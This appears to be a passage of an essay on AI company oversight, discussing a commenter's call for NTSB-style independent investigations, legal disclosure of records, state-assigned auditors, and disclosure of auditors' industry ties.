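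A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies would not agree to this, the law should require it for incidents above a set level of severity.

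A company compelled to disclose records may hand over only what the law lists. OpenAI, by contrast, went beyond the two days it had first planned and eventually supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts. A law could guard against minimal compliance by giving investigators the right to test whether the records are complete, as the researchers did with their sample of messages, and to demand whatever is missing.

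If audits were required by law, investigators would also no longer need the company to invite them back. But if the company chose its own auditor every year, an auditor who wanted to keep the contract would have much the same reason to be tactful as METR had. A state could avoid that problem by assigning auditors itself and charging the companies for the work.

It would still have to find people with the right skills and no ties to the industry. *Trust but Verify* lists where its contributors have gone since working on it. One author is now at Anthropic, another is at Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These moves do not show bias, and Cal OES needs the expertise, but they suggest that a law on audits should require auditors to disclose their ties to a company and to wait before taking a job there.
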